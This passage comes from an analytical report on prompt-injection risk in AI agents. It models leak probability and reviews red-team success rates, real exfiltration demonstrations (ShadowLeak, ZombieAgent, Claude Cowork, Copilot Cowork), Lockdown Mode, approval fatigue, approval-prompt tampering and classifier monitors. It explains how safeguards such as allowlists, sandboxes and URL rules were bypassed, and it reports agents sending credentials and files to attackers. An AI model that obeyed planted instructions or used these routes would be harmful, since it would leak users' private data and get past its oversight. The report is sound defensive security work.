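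An average such as 0.56% can hide large differences between scenarios. If the successes had been spread evenly, attacks would have worked at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The successes were concentrated in fewer, so most situations are safer than the average suggests and a few are much worse. Anthropic's test of computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, is an extreme case. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts over 14 scenarios, and every success came in one of them, where about one attempt in 13 worked.

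Repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, follow the same pattern. In The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeds 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeds 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred. If the attempts were independent, those rates would be 38% and 99%. Repeated attempts help less than the formula for n items predicts, because an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably in a situation where the model resists well. Successes are concentrated in situations where the model resists poorly, so an attacker who finds such a weak spot benefits from going back to it.

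Resistance also depends on the type of work. For its browser test, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers, people hired to break systems, in 129 environments with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5, although the two models had been about equally resistant to Shade in coding. The successful attacks on Opus 5 were all in 11 environments, where more than 40% of attempts worked. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded against either model. This is better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory Labs result, because several hundred of these attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards. However, Anthropic designed and ran the test.

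Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other. The larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups they tried. The researchers think the tools settle on a few tricks and keep rewording them. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks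 already worked, but the finding is a reason to discount any claim that rests on the number of attacks a model has survived.

Their own training method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases. When not under attack, the agent completed 65% of tasks, up from 62% before the training. Help Net Security contrasts this with PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attempts, but the agent finished only 16% of its tasks because it had lost the documents it needed.

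Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who normally can't see the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about a company's internal agent with unusual tools and instructions, but a weaker one about a product on general sale, since anyone can buy a subscription and practise on their own account. That attacker still has to guess what is in the victim's files and what the victim will ask the agent to do.

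### How common injections are

All of these tests start with an attack in place, and for the browser test Anthropic chose environments where the agent was certain to see it. So none of the rates estimates a, the chance that a page or email contains an attack. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The risk of a leak also depends on how many attacks reach the agent. Even a model that obeys only 0.2% of attacks will probably leak data sooner or later if it receives thousands of planted emails.

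No single value of a would suit every agent. Anthropic notes that one piece of text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a victim, so the risk depends on which pages an agent visits and who can write on them. An attack is less likely in a price list on a large manufacturer's own site than in the comments below a product or an email from an unknown supplier.

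A company can estimate a for its own mail by running a detector over past messages, provided that it corrects for the detector's mistakes. If the detector flags a share f of all messages, catches a share s of real attacks and wrongly flags a share r of harmless messages, then

a = (f − r)/(s − r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that it flags 300 of 100,000 emails, catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless messages. The estimate is then 0.11%, or about 111 real attacks, and two thirds of the flagged emails are harmless. If the true rate of false alarms were 0.3% instead of 0.2%, the estimate would drop to zero. The share of attacks caught, s, is also uncertain because the company can measure it only on attacks it already knows about. The method may give a usable figure for crude attacks sent to thousands of people, but not for careful emails written for one company's accounts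 department.

### Claims that the problem is solved

Some people at Anthropic think they have largely dealt with prompt injection in Claude Code. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, recalls Cat Wu telling him in a public conversation that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar later wrote on Twitter that the company should have called its post on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". Anthropic is more cautious in the post itself, where it says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk because it relies on classifiers, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

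Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, and says he would love the larger claim to be true. He had predicted a coding-agent disaster in 2026 comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and hopes he is wrong. Trajectory Labs provided some of the independent confirmation he wants, because it withheld its scenarios from Anthropic. Stronger confirmation would come from attackers who aren't paid by Anthropic, can study auto mode and adapt to it, and publish whatever they find.

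Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that his attack got past auto mode 80% of the time in a small number of runs. A reader pointed out, and Willison agreed, that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. A count of obeyed instructions would therefore miss the attack, even though the attacker gets much the same result. Because an agent can leak data while obeying only its user, a low value of o doesn't limit the chance of a leak.

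Other developers claim less. Adam Gavish of Google's security team writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. OpenAI conceded in December 2025, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on long office tasks succeed against frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has as much interest in reporting high success rates as Anthropic has in reporting low ones.

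The results do support the narrower claim that the best models now resist most attacks written for other models. In Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. It is much less certain whether this improvement would hold against attackers who target Opus 5 specifically.

### Values for the formula

For a leading model with its maker's safeguards on, facing attacks written for a wide audience, a designer could defend a value of o between 0.2% and 4%. The lower figure is the success rate of a single attempt from Gray Swan's set against Opus 5 without safeguards. The upper figure is a cautious bound based on the Trajectory Labs test, in which none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The earlier bound of 0.4% treated those attempts as independent, but Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. If a scenario always comes out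 the same way, the 720 attempts are only as informative as 72, and the bound rises to 4%.

The value of o should be higher when the attacker can practise. Attacks on the leading closed models succeeded within 15 attempts between 2% and 8.5% of the time, and with 200 attempts Shade succeeded in about a third of its coding scenarios. A designer might as well set o to 1 for the weakest open-weight models, and 1 is also the right choice for any model nobody has tested.

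With its other inputs unchanged, the worked example from the previous section gives these ask thresholds after one untrusted page.

| Basis for o | o | Ask from |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, one attempt | 0.2% | $53,500 |
| Zero in 72 scenarios, read cautiously | 4% | $2,800 |
| Astra, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | $1,300 |
| Opus 5 in coding, within 200 attempts | 32.5% | $350 |
| Weakest open-weight model, within 15 attempts | 94.3% | $124 |

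The values of o in the last three rows are for an attacker who tests attacks elsewhere and sends only one that has worked. They are calculated as if that attack were certain to work again, so the true values would be somewhat lower.

Setting o to the observed rate of zero would have a much larger effect than any choice within this range. The product a·o·x would also be zero, so the ask threshold would stay at its clean-session level of $1.12 million however much untrusted text the agent had read. After one page, the threshold is $27,400 if o is 0.4% and $2,800 if o is 4%. Zero successes in 720 attempts are compatible with all three values of o. At zero, the assistant comparing supplier quotes would open the company's $10,000 bank statements without asking even after reading fifty emails from strangers, whereas at 4% it would ask after reading one.

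## How private data gets out, and how far the exits can be closed

Published tests leave o, the chance that a model obeys an attack, uncertain by a factor of at least twenty, so a designer has good reason to work on x, the chance that data gets out once the model has obeyed. If every exit is closed, x is zero and untrusted text adds nothing to the risk of a leak, even if the model is easy to fool.

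### Ways out of a session

An outbound channel is any way a session can pass information to the outside. Emails and chat messages are the obvious ones, but the address of a web request can also carry data, and whoever runs the server can read it in the logs. As dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie*, an attacker therefore doesn't need a tool that can write to a website.

Other requests come from the user's own device. When a chat app displays an answer that includes an image, it fetches the image from whatever address the model wrote. Willison calls this kind of leak Markdown exfiltration, after the formatting language chatbots write in. The user only has to look at the answer. A link can leak data in the same way, usually after the user clicks it, although some messaging programs fetch links automatically to show a preview.

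A search query normally goes to a search company, which is no use to the attacker. But in September 2025 Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, released agents whose search tool also accepted web addresses. Willison describes how Abi Raghuram used this to steal a client list. Hidden text in a PDF made the agent "search" for an address that contained the list, and the server at that address recorded the list.

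An agent can also leave data where outsiders will find it. In the GitHub case, the agent published private details in a pull request. Work chats can expose data in a less obvious way. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* notes that anything Microsoft's agent posts in a Teams channel stays in its history, where any outsider with access could read it later.

An attacker who controls the agent needs only one of these exits, so closing nine out of ten doesn't cut x by 90%. When the harness decides whether to allow a read, it has to count every exit that may open before the session ends.

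### Why the exits are easiest to close

Willison's view that the outbound channel is the easiest part of the trifecta to remove depends on how useful the agent remains without it. The assistant comparing supplier quotes has to read the quotes, which are untrusted content, and check what the company can afford, which is private data. It could still finish the comparison without an outbound channel, and the user would only have to send the reply. The advantage over removing either of the other two parts is smaller for an agent whose whole job is to answer customers' emails.

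A check on exits is also easier to build than one that recognises attacks, which requires a person or a model to judge what a text means. The harness only has to compare the destination address with a list. This check is deterministic, meaning that the same address always gets the same result, whatever else the attacker wrote.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt that looked like routine task instructions, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes would not have detected one. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would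 have prevented the leak, which means blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

### Controls on where requests go

The strictest control is to give the agent no network connection. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files and write inside its workspace but can't use the network by default. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because an agent that can do little damage needs to ask less often.

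Many tasks need some outside access, so designers allow a list of destinations, which needs careful upkeep. When Google released Antigravity, a coding tool, in November 2025, the default list for its browser included a service that lets anyone create a page and see the requests sent to it. Salesforce's list for its customer-service agents still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Willison recounts that researchers registered the domain and received data about potential customers. Salesforce corrected the list and then stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

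A designer can also restrict addresses by where they came from. Anthropic's web fetch tool, which lets Claude open web pages, was designed to keep Claude from composing addresses itself. Claude may open only addresses that the user typed or its search tool returned, so an attacker can't have it build one out of private data. When Anthropic offered the tool to developers in September 2025, it recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive, as Willison quotes in *Claude API*.

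### What Lockdown Mode closes and leaves open

OpenAI combined several such controls in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations on OpenAI's enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and in June the company began extending it to personal accounts and small businesses. The setting removes features through which a successful attack could send data out, but doesn't try to detect attacks.

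With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also disables agent mode and deep research, in which ChatGPT reads many sources and writes a report. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web, and it may not show images in ordinary answers. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps when they conflict with its protections.

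According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, users can still upload files and share conversations when the setting is on, ChatGPT's memory still works, and Codex keeps whatever network access it had. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available, and OpenAI advises them to enable only those they trust. It also advises against enabling actions that change something in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Reading through a trusted app is less risky because it changes nothing, but it still gives the agent data worth stealing.

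OpenAI first said Lockdown Mode was for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. Its help page now recommends it to people and organisations that handle sensitive data and want stricter protection. Willison welcomes the design because no model decides what to block, so an attacker can't change that decision with injected instructions. But he also concludes that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

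OpenAI also does not promise that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. It lists apps left enabled, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. A user can also turn the setting off for a single chat. For the supplier comparison, the drawbacks of using it would be modest. ChatGPT might work from out-of-date web prices, and the user would have to upload the emailed quote and send the reply.

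### Exits that turned out to be open

Since mid-2025, researchers have repeatedly got data out of leading agents through exits that the vendor had restricted or seemed to have restricted. The leaks described here were demonstrations, not known thefts.

In June 2025 the security company Radware reported a leak in ChatGPT's deep research mode, which it named ShadowLeak. OpenAI already limited the domains from which ChatGPT's interface could load images, but in *ShadowLeak* Radware's researchers report seeing no comparable limit on the agent's own browser. If the user had connected Gmail, an email from a stranger could make the agent find an employee's name and address in the inbox and send them to any server. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so neither the user nor the employer's network monitoring could see it.

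OpenAI appears to have later used this email as an example of a persuasive injection. Radware, however, reports that the final version worked every time, not half the time. The agent at first refused to put personal details in a web address, but it complied once the email had persuaded it to encode them. Checking outgoing requests for sensitive content is therefore a weaker control than checking where they are going. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

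OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as given. In September 2025 Radware found a way round that rule too. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack in which a stranger's email supplied a large set of ready-made addresses, and the agent passed on data through its choice of which to open, without altering any. A choice among 32 addresses conveys five bits, roughly one letter, so this method suits a name or an account balance much better than a long document. The attack could reach connected mailboxes, online drives and code repositories, as well as past chats and ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. Radware doesn't explain how, but Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a short news summary, reports that OpenAI restricted the opening of links from emails, with some exceptions.

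ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent both needed a live request to the attacker's server. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced two months after the second repair, is designed to prevent such requests.

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. The machine could connect only to listed domains, which included Anthropic's own servers because the product needed them to work. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an attack using a document that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the victim's files to that account, and the filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the list. Nobody had to approve anything. One stolen file was a loan estimate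 containing financial figures and partial social security numbers.

Johann Rehberger had already found the same gap in Claude's chat product and described it in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the flaw. Anthropic has since added a filter inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the credentials of the user's own session. It now treats allowing a domain as granting access to every function the domain offers. Anthropic also says that the established isolation software in its products proved dependable, but the earlier filter, which its own engineers had built, failed.

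Microsoft's Copilot Cowork relied on approval instead of a list. Microsoft's documentation said that the agent would ask before it sent an email or posted in Teams, but it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, describes how attackers could exploit this exemption. The agent sent the user a message containing images from the attacker's server, and the image addresses included links that let anyone download the user's files. Opening the message sent those links to the attacker, possibly long after the agent had finished. The attack worked in all five trials. PromptArmor considers this a design weakness, not a bug, and suggests that administrators block downloads of sensitive files. Users could then view those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel.

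PromptArmor also found a flaw in the sandbox that was supposed to keep Copilot Cowork's code off the network. A service outside the sandbox moved files in and out and would fetch any web address it received. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* shows that a malicious script could use the service to send data out and receive commands. The attacker could read the user's emails, files and chat history, and pressing the stop button didn't end the attack. Microsoft received the report on 24 June 2026 and confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem.

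Claude's web fetch tool failed to protect private data in July 2026. Willison (2026) had admired the tool's rule that Claude could open only addresses from the user or the search tool, but Ayush Paul discovered that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. His website led Claude through a series of links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from its memories of earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

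Paul's attack uses the same principle as ZombieAgent. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates Radware's publication of ZombieAgent to 8 January, six months before Paul published. A company therefore shouldn't assume that one vendor's repair closes a known kind of gap everywhere.

### How small x has to be

These cases don't give a value for x, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts, and Radware and PromptArmor sell protection against such attacks. The time between report and repair is more useful. OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, so ChatGPT had a reported but unclosed exit on roughly 130 days of 2025. Microsoft took 56 days to fix its sandbox. Anyone who found one of these gaps independently could have used it before the report and until the fix. That makes an x of 1% hard to defend for an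 agent with live web access.

The formula shows how much certainty a company needs. Silent reading is the better choice as long as q stays below c/(h(L − B)). If A is the chance that at least one untrusted item has taken control of the model, then q = q0 + A·x, and the agent can read without asking as long as

x < (c/(h(L − B)) − q0)/A

With the invented figures from the worked example, the largest acceptable values of x are these.

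| Untrusted text in the session | Contracts ($1,000) | Bank statements ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 56% | 5.6% |
| Three supplier quotes | 19% | 1.9% |
| Fifty emails | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Three quotes, model obeys every attack | 1.9% | 0.19% |

Testing can't easily establish values as low as those in the right-hand column. To show with 95% confidence that x is below 0.19%, a company would need about 1,600 random attempts without a leak, and real attackers don't choose exits at random. So the evidence for a low value has to come from how the system is built.

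The case for treating x as near zero is strongest when a session's code has no network connection and well-tested isolation software enforces the block. Even then, the company has to check the tools that run outside the isolated environment, since Microsoft's leak came through one of them. These tools must not fetch an address the model chose or write anything an outsider can read, and the app that shows the answer must not load outside images or link previews. Lockdown Mode with every connected app switched off comes close to meeting these conditions, although ChatGPT's memory needs separate attention.

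A list of allowed destinations supports a low x only if strangers can't receive data at any of them. Any site where the attacker can open an account, upload a file or read the logs fails that test, unless the system also checks whose account the agent is using, as Anthropic's repair does. A rule about where addresses came from supports a low x only if attackers can't supply the addresses the agent chooses from. If they can, the agent's choice among even a small set of addresses can reveal an account balance, so a company should count such an exit as open for short secrets.

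Requiring approval for outgoing messages is weaker evidence than either, because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes, it doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path. If an exit is open and the attacker is targeting this company, x should be 1. The 0.5 in the worked example suits attacks sent to many people at once, where the attacker can't know which exits each agent has.

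The exits also have to stay closed after the assistant reads the private data. Suppose it opens the bank statements with its email switched off, finishes the comparison, and then has its email switched back on to answer the supplier. The statements are still in the context, and so is any instruction hidden in the supplier's message. A list of allowed recipients wouldn't help, because the supplier is a legitimate recipient. The company has to have the user send the reply, or have a fresh session write it without the statements.

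### Harm when nothing can leave

Memory can let private data out of a session whose own exits are closed. Radware's researchers had ChatGPT store instructions in its memory, so that it carried out the attacker's task before answering the user, even in new chats. They also had it store an instruction to save any sensitive information the user shared. A session with no exits could save private data in the same way, and a later session with live web access could then send it out. Anthropic expects this problem to grow because agents keep more and more material between sessions and reload it every time they start. A near-zero x is justified only if the session can't write to memory, or if every later session that loads the memory is closed too.

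An attacker may want to cause damage rather than obtain data. Anthropic says a compromised Cowork agent could still harm the files in the user's workspace folder. Cowork lets users make a folder read-only or forbid deletions. Radware changed the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice.

An agent that can't write anything can still be misled into giving a wrong answer. OpenAI warns that an instruction in an uploaded file or a cached page can distort ChatGPT's response even in Lockdown Mode. In the supplier example, text hidden in the third quote could make the assistant recommend that supplier at a worse price, and the company would lose money though no data had left. Refusing to open the bank statements wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant reads the hidden text along with the quote. The risk of a distorted answer is therefore not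 a reason to lower the ask threshold for private data. The company needs a different precaution, such as having someone check the recommendation against the original quotes before placing the order.

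## How much protection asking the user gives

The company can't close every exit, because the assistant comparing quotes may need to email all three suppliers. The harness can still ask the user before the assistant opens the bank statements. How much this helps depends on h, the share of bad reads that asking prevents. The two values for h in the worked example, 0.89 and 0.136, both come from one study that Anthropic published in August 2026.

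### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

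Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused dangerous commands, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Presumably the commands that the classifier missed also looked less dangerous to testers. A company that puts a person behind a classifier therefore can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the two separate rates.

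In the worked example, a question costs $1, and it is not worth asking at any level of sensitivity unless the read is worth more than about 1/h dollars to the user. With h at the testers' early rate of 17%, that threshold is $5.88. After fifty prompts it rises to $20, so a question that was worth asking at the start of a session may not be near the end.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the post announcing it as the default. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone whose bank statements were at stake, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anyone who reads a dangerous command carefully can see that it is dangerous, but a request to open a bank statement usually looks harmless, so even 13.6% may be too high for h.

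### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read them, though many of those rejections may be about the design rather than safety. Plans come up far less often than permission prompts, and they describe what the agent intends to do, which users can judge well.

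Users reject 3% of prompts, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, they wrongly reject at most about 3% of the harmless ones. That limit is close to the 2% that Aljumaily and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

Many users turn off some or all of the questions, which removes the protection those questions would give. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a quarter of sessions have no questions and users catch 13.6% of bad requests in the rest, the average h is about 10%.

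*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, but also on how much time they have and how tired they are. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, which they say turns users into "OK-button machines". None of the 21 lets users label data by how much they trust its source.

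### When there is something to notice

Suppose an attacker hides text in the third quote that makes the assistant ask to read the payroll records. The user wanted a price comparison, which doesn't require payroll records, so an attentive user can tell from the request that something is wrong and refuse it.

But the assistant may ask for the bank statements for a legitimate reason, with the hidden instruction taking effect only afterwards, in the reply to the supplier. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't help the user then, because there is nothing wrong with it.

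Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, similarly distinguish local from cumulative violations. A local violation, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the proposed action, while a cumulative one is visible only when earlier steps are considered too. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, but the file contains what the user said not to send.

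The bank statements are a harder case than the invoices. In the invoice case, the agent has already put the forbidden rows in report.csv by the time it asks to send the file, so the user could find them in a full history. When the assistant asks for the bank statements, no harm has happened yet. Even with a full history, the user could see only that an outsider has had the chance to plant an instruction and that the assistant could send something out.

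Asking the user helps only if they refuse bad reads more often than good ones. If the question gives them no way to tell the two apart, they will refuse the same share of each. Asking then amounts to refusing some reads at random and allowing the rest. Its value lies between the value of refusing and the value of reading silently, minus the burden of the question, so it can never exceed the better of the two. For example, a nervous user who turns down half of all requests has an h of 0.5 but gains nothing from being asked.

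Automatic reviewers have the same difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of coding tasks that had the same request and the same command, but in one task of each pair, the program that the command ran also destroyed a protected file. TS-Guard, a model that judges an action from its text and the preceding conversation, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers then ran each command in a container without a network connection and gave a reviewing model a short report of what the command had done. That reviewer blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same reviewer had blocked it in 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

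### What a useful question contains

The user knows things that the harness doesn't, such as whether the third supplier is a familiar firm and whether anyone wanted the bank statements checked. A useful question gives the user the facts to which that knowledge applies. For the supplier quotes, it might read:

> The assistant wants to open the bank statements for July to September. You asked it to "compare these three quotes" and did not mention bank statements. It says it wants to check which offers the company can afford. In this session it has read two supplier websites and an email from a sender you have never written to. It can still send email and open web pages. You can open the statements here, keep them closed, or continue in a fresh session without the suppliers' text.

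If the request names the exact item, the user can notice that three months of statements are more than the task needs. The stated reason matters most when an attacker prompted the read, because a poor reason may reveal the attack. When the read is legitimate, the reason will be good, and the user has to rely on the list of untrusted sources and open channels. If the only outside text came from a firm the company has used for ten years, the user may reasonably say yes. After the agent has read fifty emails, a complete list would be too long to read, so the harness could name the senders who are new to the user and count the rest.

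The user's approval should cover only this one read. It shouldn't also count as endorsing the supplier's email, which would mean treating the email as trusted from then on.

The fresh session gives the user a better option than approving or refusing the read. In the example, three quotes make the chance of a leak 0.003, and a leak of the statements would cost $10,000. Opening them in the current session therefore has an expected cost of about $30, while the read is worth $5. Refusing gives up that $5. In a fresh session, the user can type in the three prices and the assistant can compare them with the statements without seeing the suppliers' text, so the risk returns almost to its baseline. This is better than refusing as long as the user values the time and trouble of starting again at less than $5.

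Claude Code has a related setting that lets users clear the planning context when they approve a plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. That wouldn't be enough here, because the agent wrote the plan after reading the untrusted text, and the plan could still contain a planted instruction.

### Why the harness has to ask

The model can't be relied on to decide whether to ask the user, because an instruction that controls the model can also prevent it from asking. The harness can stop the tool call and ask the user regardless of what the model has written.

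The harness should also write the approval question shown to the user. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the attacker tampers with the approval prompt. The attacker can pad the prompt with harmless text until the dangerous part is out of view, or get the agent to produce a misleading summary. The user then approves something other than what the agent does. This works because many approval prompts take their wording from the model or from labels on the web page, and the attacker can influence both.

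Their remedy, designed for browser agents, takes the recipient, the amount and the file from the action the browser is about to carry out. It displays these details, and whether they came from the user or a web page, in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter them. Before running the action, the browser checks that it is still the one the user approved.

For a file read, the harness can take the file name from the pending call, the sources from its session log, and the open channels from its settings. Only the model can supply the reason for the read, so the harness should attribute that reason to the assistant, as the example does, and quote the user's request beside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

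Irshad and colleagues tested their card on 24 scenarios. Without it, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. However, a program stood in for the user, so the result shows that an accurate card contains enough information to stop these attacks, but not that a tired person would use it.

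### An experiment with four kinds of prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer saw one version and judged 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious, in email, document and purchasing tasks.

The first version of the prompt briefly described the action, as ordinary prompts do, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence. It quoted the user's restriction word for word, named the exact action, and explained in plain words what the action would do in combination with earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It also linked to the events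 behind that explanation. The volunteer still had to judge whether the action broke the user's rule.

| Prompt | Malicious actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

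Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging that information is less certain. After adjustment for differences between tasks and volunteers, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth version than with the third, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both versions had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

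In the worked example, after one untrusted page and with each question costing $1, a short description makes asking the best choice for losses between about $3,150 and $6,510. The consequence prompt widens that range to between $2,260 and $13,600, so the assistant could ask about the $10,000 bank statements instead of having to refuse. But people also took twice as long to answer the consequence prompt. If its cost doubles too, the range is about $3,620 to $9,320. The assistant would then start asking at a slightly higher loss than with the short description, and the only benefit would be at the upper end, where users could approve reads that the agent would otherwise refuse.

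These percentages are probably too optimistic for real use. Half the actions the volunteers saw were malicious, and judging them was their only task. With ordinary prompts, they refused 45% of malicious actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study, where each session contained only one dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. They also warn that a confident but wrong statement of an action's consequence could mislead people, so they want missing evidence to be shown as missing. Their experiment doesn't establish a value of h for reads of private data either, because the volunteers judged several kinds of action.

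### A classifier in place of the user

If people tire of answering, a company could let a classifier decide instead. Anthropic's classifier for auto mode works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons about any action the first flags before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4%, but the classifier then missed 5.7% of simulated attempts to send data out, up from 1.8%.

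The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or anything the agent wrote to explain itself. Anthropic removes the results so that hostile text in them can't reach the classifier, and the explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If a web page tells the agent to post a file of passwords to some address, the classifier doesn't need the page, because the user's messages show that the user never asked for the passwords to go there.

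Published miss rates vary with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| 1,000 simulated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
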